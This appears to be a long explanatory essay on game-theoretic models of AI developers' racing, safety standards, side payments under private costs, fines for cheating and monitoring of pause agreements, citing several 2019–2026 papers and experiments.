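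Stangenberg and Xu compared three versions of a game. In the first, with 42 players, nobody could learn anything about the target in advance. In the second, with 100, each player could pay 10 cents for a private signal that was right 90% of the time. In the third, with 127, players could also see whether their partner had bought a signal, though not what it showed. Pairs reached the target 27% of the time in the first version, 39% in the second and 50% in the third.

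Two signals about the same target agreed 82% of the time, so a player who received a high signal could expect a partner who had also bought one to have seen the same. Giving all 10 units was still a risk unless the partner did so too. When purchases were private, only 35% of buyers planned to give 5 units after a low signal and 10 after a high one, compared with 68% when players could see that their partner had also bought a signal. Pairs in which both players had bought signals succeeded 69% of the time when purchases were visible and 54% when they were private.

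The players chose whether to buy a signal, so buyers may have been more cooperative to begin with. To check this, Stangenberg and Xu ran versions in which they assigned the signals. The benefit of information alone disappeared, but players with a signal still contributed more when they knew that their partner had one too. A programming error affected about 6% of the observations in some sessions. Stangenberg and Xu recalculated the results and found no sign that the error had changed how people played.

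Unlike in a standard global game, both players in this experiment benefited from success whether or not they had contributed. The game resembles a safety standard that protects everyone when nobody is sure how many members it needs. Two students risking a few euros differ greatly from five companies with shareholders, but the mechanism doesn't require anyone to reveal a secret. If two rival developers openly commissioned studies of how many members a standard needs, each could take the other's study as a sign of serious interest in joining, even if neither published the results.

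## What rivalry between AI developers adds

In the models so far, a developer that stays out saves its own cost of joining but takes nothing from the developers that join. In practice, it may also take customers, investors and researchers from them.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models labs competing for a commercial prize and gives a formula for how much a delay lowers a lab's odds of winning it. Each month of head start multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by the same factor. In the main calibration, a one-year head start multiplies them by 2.5. Suppose three labs are level and a standard would delay each lab that joins by a year.

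| Rivals that join | Chance of the prize if the lab joins | Chance if it stays out |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17% | 33% |
| One | 22% | 42% |
| Both | 33% | 55% |

A lab that joins is better off when its rivals join too, and if all three join, none loses ground. But a lab that stays out also does best when its rivals join, because it is then the only one moving at full speed. A lab loses about 16 percentage points by joining if neither rival joins, and about 22 if both do. It therefore has even more to gain from staying out once its rivals have slowed down, so the familiar complaint that a lab can't slow down unless its rivals do describes only part of the problem.

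How much a member loses by joining also depends on which rival stays out. If the one outsider is level with the two members, each member's chance falls from 33% to 22%. If the outsider starts two years behind, each member's chance falls only from 46% to 42%. A lab therefore can't work out its own cost of joining without knowing how close the outsiders are, and perhaps only the outsiders know that.

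### Safe or fast

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models a race between two teams that takes many rounds to finish. An unsafe team skips precautions and moves s times as fast as a safe one, but it runs a risk p of a setback that wipes out its gains. The first team to finish takes the prize, and teams that finish together share it.

The values below approximate one team's payoff per round when the prize is much larger than anything the teams earn along the way. The unit is the prize divided by the number of rounds a safe team needs.

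| | Rival is safe | Rival is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 1/2 | 0 |
| Unsafe | (1 − p) × s | (1 − p) × s/2 |

If cutting corners makes a team s times as fast, two safe teams do better than two unsafe ones when the risk p is above 1 − 1/s, or 33% for s = 1.5. But teams copy whichever conduct earns more instead of choosing jointly. In the long run, the risk-dominant conduct usually prevails, which is the one that does better against a rival equally likely to be safe or unsafe. Safe conduct is risk-dominant only if p is above 1 − 1/(3s), or 78% for the same s.

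When the risk is between 33% and 78%, unsafe conduct spreads even though both teams would earn more if both were safe. For risks up to 67%, a team would cut corners even against a rival it knew to be safe. From 67% to 78%, two safe teams would have no reason to change, but unsafe conduct still prevails because a safe team earns nothing against an unsafe one.

With more than two teams, the upper limit rises until safe conduct does not prevail at any level of risk. A larger group is more likely to contain a team that cuts corners, and that team wins. The pattern can reverse in a very long race, where most of a team's earnings come from the individual rounds. Safe conduct then usually prevails, sometimes even when the teams would earn more by moving faster.

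Han and colleagues conclude that forcing teams to be safe does harm when the risk is below 33%. However, they measure welfare by the teams' own average earnings, so harm to the public from an accident wouldn't count. Their teams also know each other's speeds, costs and risks, and some respond to what the rival did in the previous round.

### When one lab slows down

In Gan's full model, three identical labs each choose what share of their computing power to spend on making models more capable. They choose once and keep to that share. The race starts with an AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and ends with one that surpasses human scientists in every field. A catastrophe at any lab destroys what all three have at stake. A lab's expected payoff is

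chance of no catastrophe × discount for delay × (prize × chance of winning it + own value),

where the prize is worth three times a lab's own value.

A lab hurries because it prefers an earlier payoff, bears only a third of the danger its speed creates, and has a better chance of the prize if it gets ahead. A racing lab therefore accepts another month of delay only if the delay cuts *cumulative hazard*, the sum of the monthly risks, by at least 8.3 percentage points. A common rule that set one speed for all three labs to maximise their joint payoff would require a cut of only 0.25 points. Competition for the prize accounts for about 7.5 points of the difference, even though the total prize is the same however fast the labs go.

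| | Computing power spent on capability | Length of the race | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three labs race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| One lab slows to the common rule's pace | 0.06% for that lab, 35% for the others | about 20 months for the others | 57% |
| Common rule for all three | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

When one lab slows down alone, the reduction in the chance of catastrophe is 27% as large as under the common rule. Most of this reduction comes from the lab's own restraint, which would lower the chance to about 61% even if the other two labs did not slow down. The rest comes from the other two labs also slowing down somewhat.

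The figure of 27% understates how useful one lab's restraint is, because removing one source of danger lowers the chance of catastrophe less while others remain. If labs slowed down one after another and the remaining ones never reacted, that chance would fall from 75% to 61%, then to 39%, then to 6%, with each lab reducing it by more than the one before. Measured by cumulative hazard, one lab's restraint achieves about two fifths of what the common rule does.

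Cooperation is hard to start because, with Gan's numbers, a lab that slows down alone loses about a fifth of its expected payoff, while each rival's more than doubles. Under the common rule, all three labs' expected payoffs would more than triple. But if two labs had already slowed to that pace, the third could raise its expected payoff by about 40% by racing. It would face a 39% chance of catastrophe instead of 6%, but its chance of winning the prize would rise from 33% to 96%. Gan therefore concludes that a voluntary pledge on speed wouldn't hold.

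Milder restraint gives similar proportions. If one lab cuts its capability share to 10%, the chance of catastrophe is 68%, compared with 52% if all three do, so one lab acting alone achieves 30% of the reduction that all three would achieve together. The number of labs matters more. The chance of catastrophe would be 53% with two racing labs and 81% with four, assuming that the number of labs doesn't change the total danger at any given speed.

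A standard that requires more safety work but doesn't regulate speed loses part of its effect. If every lab had to raise the share of its computing power spent on safety from 5% to 25%, the racing labs would speed up, and the chance of catastrophe would fall only to 54%. Adding a common rule on speed would lower it to 4%. Gan therefore expects the White House Accord to reduce risk somewhat without slowing the race.

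These figures illustrate a mechanism and are not forecasts. The 75% comes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan notes that surveys of AI researchers give medians of 5% to 10%. Gan also assumed that racing labs spend half their computing power on capability, then adjusted the strength of competition until they did, so the model can't show that competition causes that speed. If racing carried a chance of catastrophe below about 12%, no strength of competition would fit that assumption. The model also has no private information, since each lab knows every other lab's costs and speed.

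### Whether racing is inevitable

Many critics of a pause argue that a lab or state would lose too much by stopping while others continue. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) quotes the American Enterprise Institute, a US think tank, which warned that a unilateral moratorium would "hand an enormous advantage to China". Gan's result seems to support the critics, but it depends on the assumption that labs choose their speed only once, which means rivals can't respond if a lab breaks a pledge.

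Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, studied two firms that can change speed at any moment and can see each other's progress. The safe level of capability rises at a steady rate g, slower than the firms' top speed of 1. Whenever the leading firm is above that level, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits for good. A firm's profits grow with its own capability at a rate α and shrink with its rival's at a smaller rate β.

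In the simplest case, the risk of disaster per unit of time is a constant, λ, whenever the leader is above the safe level. Two firms start exactly at that level. If both race, their profits grow faster by (1 − g)(α − β) than if both keep pace with safety, but they face the risk λ. So both prefer to keep pace if

λ > (1 − g)(α − β).

A firm facing a rival that will race whatever happens makes a different comparison. By keeping pace it gives up (1 − g)α in growth, because its rival's capability rises either way, and in return it avoids the risk for as long as it stays in front. It therefore keeps racing if

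λ < (1 − g)α.

The second figure is higher than the first, so there are three cases. If α is 2, β is 1 and g is one half, the figures are 0.5 and 1. When λ is below 0.5, the firms can't keep pace permanently, because either would gain by racing. When λ is between 0.5 and 1, racing and keeping pace are both equilibria. When λ is above 1, a firm would slow down even against a rival determined to race, so unconditional racing is no longer an equilibrium.

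In the middle case, both firms hold back as long as neither has ever sped up. If one does, both race permanently, and neither would start that race because both would earn less from it. But the same firms would also keep racing if each expected the other to. In one example, a leader that slows down until a determined rival catches up, then resumes racing, loses about 1.5% of its expected profits, a small loss but enough to deter it from slowing down.

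All this helps only if the firms start near the safe level. If capability is already far above it, the leader keeps racing, because waiting for safety to catch up would take too long and be dangerous in the meantime. Faster safety research, greater danger and more patient firms all make restraint easier to sustain. Fudenberg and Koh don't estimate the rates for real companies, so we can't tell from their model which of the three cases the AI industry is in.

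It does show that racing isn't inevitable just because a lab that stopped alone would lose. Whether a pledge can hold depends on how much danger the firms themselves face and how quickly they would notice a breach and respond to it. Gan assumes no such response.

### What labs can see of each other's progress

A lab's best model is often unreleased. Fudenberg and Koh also studied firms whose new capabilities become visible, profitable and dangerous only after a fixed delay. A firm that secretly races during the delay builds a lead before its rival can respond, and it keeps that lead if both then race at top speed. When the danger is between the lower and upper figures, restraint survives only if the delay is short enough. Below the lower figure, restraint fails however short the delay is, and above the upper figure, it can survive any delay. With the same α, β and g as before, and a discount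 rate of 3, the longest delay that still allows restraint is about seven times as long when λ is 0.9 as when it is 0.6.

Evaluators inside companies could therefore make restraint easier by reporting on unreleased models. The firms in this theoretical model know everything else about each other, including how much each would lose by slowing down.

Earlier work suggests the opposite. According to Roussel and colleagues, teams in a 2016 model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman skimp on safety when they know too much about a rival's progress, making a catastrophe more likely. Roussel and colleagues also expect, though they have not modelled it, that more doubt about who is ahead would make a moratorium easier to sustain.

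The two results apply to different situations. If each lab decides only once, better information may mainly reveal that the race is close, which is when cutting corners is most tempting. If labs decide repeatedly, information also lets each one see and respond to what the others do. A standard with regular reports is closer to the repeated case, but the first report could still do harm if it showed two labs that they were nearly tied.

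Two other models treat uncertainty in races more directly. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024) examined how incomplete information about rivals' capabilities affects investment in safety. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) studied a race to use a risky technology in which waiting allows more learning, as Fudenberg and Koh describe it. But while a lab waits, a less cautious rival may use the technology first. In both papers the uncertainty is about capability or the technology, not about what it would cost a rival to comply with a standard.

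### When losing control is worse than losing the race

The labs in Gan's model and the firms in Fudenberg and Koh's can lose no more than their own future profits. For a state, losing control of an AI far more capable than people could be much worse than coming second. Roussel and colleagues include this risk in a model of two rival states that each choose to race or pause. Racing improves a state's chance of winning, but a state that wins by racing has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe for both. A state that wins after pausing causes no catastrophe.

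The decision depends on how bad a catastrophe would be compared with how good winning safely would be. In this table, the two states are equally capable, and a figure of 2 means the catastrophe is twice as bad as winning safely is good. Technological uncertainty measures how much luck, rather than a lead or extra speed, determines who wins.

| Winner's advantage | Technological uncertainty | Pauses if the other pauses | Pauses whatever the other does |
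|---|---|---|---|
| Winner takes all | Low (0.1) | above 1.6 | above 8.9 |
| Winner takes all | Moderate (0.2) | above 0.8 | above 2.2 |
| 70% of that | Low (0.1) | above 0.8 | above 5.9 |

When the cost of a catastrophe falls between the two figures in a row, each state will pause if it trusts the other to do the same. A government that thinks human extinction is a realistic outcome would presumably put that cost well above 10 and pause on its own in all three rows. A government that fears only a costly accident might race in all of them. In this model, the argument about inevitability therefore depends largely on what leaders believe a catastrophe would mean.

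The state in front has less to gain from racing, so it needs less reason to pause than the state behind. If its lead is large enough, it pauses even though it expects the other to race, because it will probably win anyway.

In the paper's model, when both states pause, one of them still wins the race, only more slowly and with no risk. The paper's "moratorium" is therefore closer to an agreement on perfect safety than to a ban. The payoffs would be different if neither state could win during the pause.

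Roussel and colleagues also assume that both states know and agree on how bad a catastrophe would be, and they leave differing beliefs to later work. They cite open letters, polls, new safety institutes and Executive Order 14110 (no longer in force) as evidence that governments increasingly fear a loss of control. The paper is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, and two of its seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a ban on superintelligence.

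### How people behave in a race

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, turned a race of this kind into an online game. They recruited 471 people and analysed the decisions of 338. Players were paired as rival companies. In each round, both chose simultaneously between Safe, which moved them forward one step, and Unsafe, which moved them forward one and a half steps and always gave a higher immediate payoff.

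The game lasted at least five rounds, and each round from the fifth onwards had a 20% chance of being the last. The player who was further ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2. A winner who had played Unsafe could lose everything. The chance of this rose with the share of rounds in which they had played Unsafe, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. Players could see each other's moves, earnings, risk and position, so they knew far more about each other than AI companies do.

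Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han predicted that players would choose more safely with a maximum risk of 90% than with 60%, and that people's general attitude to risk would affect their choices. The data supported neither prediction. Players chose Unsafe 56% of the time in both the 60% and 90% groups, and 64% of the time in the 10% group, which the researchers added later.

The prize rules may explain why so many people took the risk. Suppose a game lasts nine rounds and one player is always safe. If the second player is too, they share the prize and each expects a total of 59 units. A single Unsafe round puts the second player half a step ahead, which is enough to win the whole prize. Even with a maximum risk of 90%, one Unsafe round in nine carries only a 10% chance of losing everything, so the second player's expected total rises to about 99. Few real safety shortcuts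 offer such a large gain for so little risk.

The clearest pattern was that players copied each other. A player's odds of choosing Unsafe were roughly twice as high if the rival had just chosen it. Seeing each other's moves therefore didn't produce lasting restraint, though a race of about nine rounds leaves little time to build it. The copying result comes from an analysis the researchers hadn't planned, and the association may not be causal.

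The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is weaker. When both players had just chosen Safe, players who were behind were more likely to switch to Unsafe. This result was barely statistically significant when the analysis accounted for players' first moves, and not significant otherwise. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe while their rival chose Safe, the estimated effect of being behind was in the opposite direction. The experiment also had no version without a rival, so we can't tell how much of the risk-taking was due to competition.

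### Hidden costs in a race

Han, Gan, Fudenberg and Koh, and Roussel all assume that each player knows what restraint would cost the others, and none sets a minimum number of members for a standard to work. The cost cutoff therefore doesn't follow from any AI race model discussed here, and applying it to AI developers is an inference from the general theory of collective action.

The two kinds of model are easy to combine in a simple case. The earlier example had five developers with independent costs, v at 2 and four signatures needed. Suppose rivalry means that each member also loses a fixed amount of business to each developer that stays out, whether or not the standard works. A developer that signs then loses business to every outsider and gives up the business it would have taken from every other member. Each of its four rivals is either an outsider or a member, so rivalry adds four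 times the fixed amount to its cost of signing, whoever else signs.

Without rivalry, the standard works 76% of the time in the best equilibrium. If each developer that signs loses $2 million to each one that doesn't, that falls to 66%, and at $3.1 million it falls to about 50%. Just above $3.1 million, nobody signs in the only equilibrium, although a working standard would still be worth $200 million to each developer. If the standard needed all five signatures, the best equilibrium would survive losses of up to $25 million per rival, because any one developer's refusal would make the standard fail.

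Developers act on the losses they expect, which may differ from the losses they would actually suffer. If each wrongly believed that its rivals were close behind and would take $4 million from it instead of $2 million, none would sign a standard that would otherwise have worked two times out of three.

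## Side payments, cost reports and verification

A standard can benefit a group overall and still cost one member more than that member gains. The others could pay that member to join, which would be simple if everyone knew the costs. When costs are private, the others have to ask, and each member knows that its answer affects how much it pays or receives.

### Two companies report their costs

Suppose a standard works only if two companies both sign. If they do, it is worth $100 million to each. Signing costs a company $20 million with probability 0.6 and $140 million with probability 0.4, and only the company knows which. The total benefit exceeds the total cost unless both companies have high costs, so the standard should go ahead 84% of the time.

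The companies agree to report their costs, to go ahead if the reported total is below $200 million, and to split the gain equally. If one reports $20 million and the other $140 million, the first pays the second $60 million, and each ends up $20 million better off.

A low-cost company that expects its rival to report honestly gains $56 million on average by telling the truth. If it instead claims a cost of $140 million, the deal fails when the rival's cost is high, and the company gains nothing. When the rival's cost is low, the company collects the $60 million and gains $140 million in total. The company therefore exaggerates, because doing so gains it $84 million on average.

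The rival has the same incentive to exaggerate, and if both do, the standard does not go ahead. In equilibrium, low-cost companies exaggerate about 58% of the time, and the standard goes ahead only 44% of the time.

A smaller payment makes exaggeration less tempting. With these numbers, low-cost companies report honestly only if the payment is at most $32 million. But a high-cost company loses $40 million by signing and refuses any payment below that, so no payment satisfies both conditions. Payments between two companies that report the same cost don't help, because they benefit one at the other's expense.

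Under the best rule that both companies would accept, the payment is $40 million, and the companies abandon the standard one time in seven when their reports differ. The risk of losing the deal gives low-cost companies a reason to report their costs honestly, and the standard goes ahead 77% of the time. However, the companies would have to give up a deal they both know is worthwhile, and they would be tempted to revive it the next day.

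### If nobody may refuse

The problem disappears if the high-cost company has to take part. Bierbrauer (2009), in *On the Legitimacy of Coercion for the Financing of Public Goods*, credits this result to d'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet (1979) and Arrow (1979), who showed that a group can provide a public good efficiently even when its members' preferences are private.

The method pays each member for the average effect of its report on the others. In the example, a high report stops the standard whenever the rival's cost is also high, which saves the rival $40 million. The rival's cost is high 40% of the time, so a high report saves it $16 million more on average than a low one. The low-cost company therefore pays the high-cost company $16 million when their reports differ. These payments give each company a reason to consider its effect on the other, so both report honestly and the standard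 goes ahead whenever it should.

A high-cost company with a low-cost rival still loses $24 million under this rule and would refuse if it could. But a company that didn't yet know its own cost would expect to gain about $38 million, so it would agree to be bound.

Bierbrauer bases his argument on this difference in timing. People who don't yet know how often they will cross a bridge may all accept a tax to build it, even though some will hardly use it. By the same reasoning, AI companies might more readily accept binding rules for models they will train in five years than for a model they are about to release.

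### If anyone may refuse

Myerson and Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that, even with only one buyer and one seller, no scheme that lets either side refuse can keep both honest and complete every worthwhile deal if the range of possible values to the buyer overlaps the range of possible costs to the seller. Slechten summarises this result in *Environmental agreements under asymmetric information*.

Suppose one developer (the buyer) wants to pay a rival (the seller) to delay a release. The delay is worth between $0 and $100 million to the buyer and costs the seller between $0 and $100 million, with every value equally likely. To keep both sides honest, neither side's report can affect the price it pays or receives. The buyer could pay the seller's reported cost, and the seller could receive the buyer's reported value. If the value is $70 million and the cost is $40 million, the buyer pays $40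 million and the seller receives $70 million, which leaves a $30 million shortfall.

The shortfall always equals the whole gain from the deal, because each side must receive the full gain to report honestly, but the deal produces that gain only once. Myerson and Satterthwaite showed that no other scheme can remove the shortfall without outside money. A government could supply that money by paying the members, but doing part of their work for them instead can lower the chance of success.

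Güth and Hellwig, and later Mailath and Postlewaite, extended the result to public goods. Large groups do worst. Suppose a treaty is worth $80 million to each of 100 states, each state's cost is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $100 million, and any state can veto the treaty. On average, the states would gain $3 billion in total. But one state's report rarely decides whether the treaty goes ahead, so each can claim the maximum cost at almost no risk. Honest reporting then requires paying every state about the same amount, whatever it reports. A state with a cost of $100 million needs at least $20 million to accept the treaty. Paying that to all 100 states would take $2 billion, and there is nobody to provide it.

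This difficulty arises only if some costs may exceed the value of success. In the five-developer example where v is 2, nobody needed compensation, and requiring all five signatures was enough.

Linked costs can also make false reports easier to detect. If one company reports that auditors are scarce and four others report that they are plentiful, the first report looks doubtful. Slechten notes that, in theory, checking reports against each other can remove the whole advantage a company gets from private information about its costs. The method is less effective when a company's cost can't be inferred from its beliefs about the others' costs.

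### Laws and treaties

Because a government can compel the labs in its territory, it can impose a standard that is worthwhile overall even if some labs would lose by it, and it can tax some labs to compensate others. Hidden costs alone do not prevent this. No authority can compel a state to join a treaty, so a treaty has to be acceptable to every state, including those with high costs.

A worthwhile agreement would face ten possible refusals if ten frontier labs in two countries each had a veto, but only two if both governments can bind their own labs. The labs' costs still matter because labs can lobby, and each government also has a political cost that only it knows. But exaggerating costs does much less damage when two parties bargain than when many do. The United States currently gives up this advantage for model testing, because Executive Order 14409 and the White House Accord are both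 voluntary.

Bierbrauer compares a planner who serves the public with one who serves only himself. If people can be compelled to take part, both planners provide the efficient amount of the public good, but the selfish one keeps the entire gain. A right to refuse makes provision less efficient but leaves people with part of the benefit. He similarly concludes that if a regulator hands the task to a profit-maximising firm, the firm should not have the power to charge people more than the good is worth to them. The same caution seems sensible if a government ever gives an AI standards body run by the largest companies power over their smaller competitors.

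No global authority can tax AI labs, so *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (Kapelko, 2026) proposes a voluntary way to fund safety research. An intermediary would arrange deals in which labs share computing power and data, and would spend the fees it charged on the research. Labs would pay if the fee were lower than both their gain from the deal and the cost of arranging one themselves. Such deals would also speed up AI development, so the fee has to reflect the added danger. Kapelko shows that the scheme can backfire if the research it funds also makes models more capable. If the fee depended on each lab's gain, labs would also have a reason to understate their gains.

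### What talk can achieve

Companies can also tell each other whether they plan to join. Economists call this *cheap talk*, because the messages cost nothing to send and bind nobody. If exactly two signatures are needed and exactly two companies say they will sign, each has good reason to follow through. But a company with a moderate cost may say it won't sign, hoping that others will go ahead without it.

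Palfrey and Rosenthal tested this in a second version of their 1991 experiment with private endowments, in which each player could send one of two messages before deciding. Players' decisions depended heavily on the messages they received, but the messages they sent followed the theory less closely. The overall results were mixed.

Palfrey, Rosenthal and Roy (2017), in *How cheap talk enhances efficiency in threshold public goods games*, compared three kinds of communication: choosing between two messages, choosing from a longer list of numbers, and unrestricted text chat. The working-paper version, *How Cheap Talk Enhances Efficiency in Public Goods Games* (2015), reports that in groups of three needing two contributors, only chat produced significant gains. Groups that could chat did as well as the theory says is possible with that kind of communication. This result is encouraging for negotiators,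 who can talk freely, although three students in a laboratory have much less to gain from misleading each other than rival companies do.

Companies can make their statements more believable by sending *costly signals*, which cost the sender money or put its reputation at risk. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, describes four kinds for AI. A company or government can make a public promise that would be embarrassing to break, or spend money upfront, for example on testing facilities. It can also accept later costs, such as continuing verification, or make investments that may eventually pay for themselves, such as models whose workings are easier to interpret.

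A company that builds an expensive testing centre gives its rivals a reason to expect it to join the standard. Such spending is less useful for deciding on compensation, because it can show that a company is willing to comply but not that its costs are high, which a company asking for payment needs to prove.

### Climate agreements with hidden costs

Economists have studied this problem most closely for climate and pollution treaties. In Slechten's model, two countries share the benefit of every pollution cut equally, and cuts become more expensive as they get deeper. A country that is twice as efficient as the other can make the same cut at half the cost. Without a treaty, each country makes only half the cuts that would be best for both, because it ignores the other's share of the benefit.

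Suppose average efficiency is 1, and each country's own efficiency is equally likely to be anything within a distance γ of that average. To get efficient countries to make deep cuts instead of pretending to be inefficient, a treaty has to reward them for each unit they cut. The money comes from the countries themselves, so the least efficient kind of country ends up paying. Before payments, it gains (1 + γ)/8 from the treaty, and it then pays γ/2 on average. It joins willingly only if

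γ ≤ 1/3.

The fully efficient treaty is therefore possible only if the most efficient possible country is at most twice as efficient as the least efficient possible one. AI developers may well differ by more than that, since some already run many of the tests a standard would require.

An international agency could measure and certify each country's costs before the talks. Certification would make the efficient treaty possible again, but a country that accepts it can no longer gain by exaggerating its costs. If countries decide before they know their own costs, both accept certification only when γ is at least 0.93, meaning the most efficient possible country is at least about 27 times as efficient as the least efficient. For γ between 1/3 and 0.91, neither accepts, even though certification would allow a better treaty.

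Extreme uncertainty makes certification attractive because a treaty without it would achieve little, and because a country is then less likely to profit from secrecy. If countries already know their own costs when they decide, refusing also suggests that a country's costs are low, since high-cost countries lose little by proving theirs. Slechten finds that, in this case, certification can win general acceptance once γ is above 0.4.

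The 1979 convention on cross-border air pollution followed a similar sequence. It contained no emission targets, but its 33 signatories set up joint monitoring and research. Negotiators later used computer models from international research projects to calculate national cuts for a 1994 sulphur protocol, which made it harder for a country to misstate its position. AI companies could likewise jointly fund a study of what a set of safety tests costs before arguing over who must run them.

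Martimort and Sand-Zantman (2013), in *A Mechanism Design Approach to Climate Agreements*, propose a treaty in which countries choose between two options instead of reporting their costs. A country can pay a fixed contribution and carry on as before, or pay a larger one and receive a subsidy for every unit of pollution it cuts. Countries with high costs choose the first option and countries with low costs choose the second, so each country's choice shows whether its costs are high or low.

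In one of their examples, each country keeps 65% of the benefit of its own cuts, and the most efficient countries are twice as efficient as the least. The least efficient 30% choose the fixed contribution. Their formulas imply that offering this simple choice achieves about three quarters of the improvement possible if everyone knew the costs. An AI standard could similarly let a developer either pay into a testing fund or do the full set of tests and draw on the fund.

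The scheme relies on the treaty collapsing if any country refuses to join. If the other members would keep the treaty going, a small country could refuse, save its contribution and lose almost nothing. Martimort and Sand-Zantman show that, with many small countries, such a treaty achieves nothing. Members could instead threaten to make no cuts if a country refused, not even cuts that would benefit themselves. Full efficiency would then be possible, but nobody would believe the threat.

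A country that joins may also fail to pay. In this scheme, countries with high costs contribute only money. If the money is due only after the others have made their cuts, the high-cost countries may prefer to keep it.

### Fines for cheating

An AI developer could join a standard and secretly ignore it. How well inspectors can detect this affects who joins, because honest developers worry that rivals will cheat and that inspectors will wrongly accuse them.

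An illustrative forum post from 2026 models one developer that can comply, cheat or stay out. The numbers are invented and given here in billions of euros. Membership is worth 0.48 and compliance costs 0.20. A cheat avoids that cost and gains another 0.35, but spends 0.10 on hiding the breach. Inspectors have a 50% chance of sanctioning a cheat and a 6% chance of mistakenly sanctioning an honest member.

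| Fine | Gain from complying | Gain from cheating | What the developer does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.23 | 0.33 | Joins and cheats |
| 1.46 | 0.19 | 0.00 | Joins and complies |
| 3.00 | 0.10 | −0.77 | Joins and complies |
| 5.00 | −0.02 | −1.77 | Stays out |

Complying beats cheating once the fine exceeds 0.45/0.44, or about 1.02. Joining honestly beats staying out as long as the fine is below 0.28/0.06, or about 4.67. A fine that is too low doesn't reduce membership, so every developer could join a standard without any of them changing their behavior.

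Better detection lowers the minimum fine without affecting honest members. If inspectors caught 75% of cheats instead of 50%, a fine of 0.65 would be enough, and the upper limit would remain 4.67. More false accusations raise the minimum fine and lower the upper limit. If inspectors caught 50% of cheats but wrongly sanctioned 12% of honest members, the fine would have to be between 1.18 and 2.33. If they wrongly sanctioned more than about 19%, no fine would work.

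The regulator can set a fine that works without knowing each company's exact compliance cost. If that cost could be anything from 0.10 to 0.30, any fine between 1.25 and 3.00 would keep every such company honest and in the standard. A regulator that chose a fine in this range could avoid asking for cost reports, which give companies an incentive to exaggerate their costs.

The value of membership depends on the share of frontier capacity that verified members hold. In the example, members hold 60% of frontier capacity, and with a fine of 1.46 an honest developer needs verified coverage of at least 36% for joining to be worthwhile. If inspectors could verify only half of the members' capacity, verified coverage would be 30%, and an honest developer would do better to stay out. Poor verification can therefore discourage joining even if nobody is cheating.

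### Why verification gets harder over time

Fines are of little use between rival powers. If one secretly breaks an agreement to pause AI development, the other's main remedy is to restart its own programme before it loses its lead. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, calculates how long that remedy can sustain a pause.

In his main example, one country leads and the other is six months behind. Both stop making their models more capable but continue safety research. If the follower secretly resumed capabilities work at the start of the pause, it would need 12 months to catch up. That is twice its original lag, because about four fifths of its initial progress comes from copying the leader, and there is less to copy as the gap closes.

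Each country gets a payoff of 2.5 if both pause and 1.0 if both race. A country that secretly advances gets 3.2 if the other side doesn't find out in time, and 1.0 if the other side does find out in time and restarts. Cheating therefore stops being worthwhile once the chance of timely detection reaches 32%. Each country would give up as much as 1.5 of its payoff for monitoring, because that is how much more it gets when both pause than when both race.

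The number of chips keeps growing during the pause. Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months, so a breach that starts later needs less time to succeed. Inspectors then have to work faster, which costs more.

| Month of the pause | Time the follower needs to catch up | Cost to each country of enough monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 months | 0.86 |
| 12 | 8.6 months | 1.20 |
| 18 | 7.1 months | 1.46 |
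| 24 | 5.7 months | 1.80 |

The cost passes 1.5 after 18.9 months, and from then on neither country would willingly pay for enough monitoring, even though the follower is no closer to the leader than when the pause began. If monitoring cost half as much, the pause could last until month 31.8. If it cost twice as much, the pause could not start. If the follower committed to matching the leader's safety research, and inspectors checked that it did, the pause would be safer and so more valuable, and would extend to month 25.5. The AI Futures Project has proposed a five-year pause, far longer than any of these.

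Rivals have less time to respond when they are more evenly matched. For example, a follower six months behind the leader but with equal computing power would catch up in 4.4 months. An agreement that could not begin at the original monitoring cost could begin at half that cost.

These dates depend on payoffs and monitoring costs that Gan chose for illustration. He counts being overtaken during the pause as a defeat, although in his simulation the leader restarts on schedule and still finishes first. He assumes that monitoring findings are always correct, so honest countries never face false accusations. The only cost of monitoring in his model is money, which leaves out the risk that inspections expose military or commercial secrets.

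Deterring a breach also costs much less than preventing one. With a 32% chance of detection, a country that cheats anyway succeeds 68% of the time. Cutting that success rate to 10% at the start of the pause would cost each country about 5.2, more than three times what the pause is worth to it.

Gan's two countries know each other's payoffs, but real governments don't. Suppose the leader suspects that a successful breach is worth 4.0 to the follower instead of 3.2. Deterring a breach would then require a 50% chance of detection, and the monitoring would cost slightly more than 1.5 even in the first month. The agreement would fail at the outset, even if a breach were really worth only 3.2 to the follower. The follower could deny that a breach was worth 4.0, but it would have the same reason to deny it if the suspicion were correct.

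## Commitments that bind only if enough others commit

In most of the examples so far, a developer that signs a standard bears its cost even if too few others sign. Drafters can remove that risk by stating that no signatory is bound until enough companies have signed. Economists call this a *refund rule*, after fundraisers that return people's money when a campaign misses its target.

### How refunds change the cutoff

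A signature still brings a developer the value of success, v, only when exactly q − 1 others sign. But under a refund rule the developer pays its cost c only when at least q − 1 others sign, so its gain from signing is

v × (chance that exactly q − 1 others sign) − c × (chance that at least q − 1 others sign).

The developer signs if this is positive, so the cutoff is

c* = v × (chance that exactly q − 1 others sign) / (chance that at least q − 1 others sign).

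The fraction is the chance that the developer's signature is decisive, given that the standard takes effect once it signs. With five developers, four signatures needed, v at 2 and costs equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, the equation becomes

c* = 8 × (1 − c*) / (4 − 3c*).

Its solution is about 0.845, compared with 0.809 without refunds. The standard works 83% of the time instead of 76%, and the developers' average total gain rises from 5.9 to 6.7.

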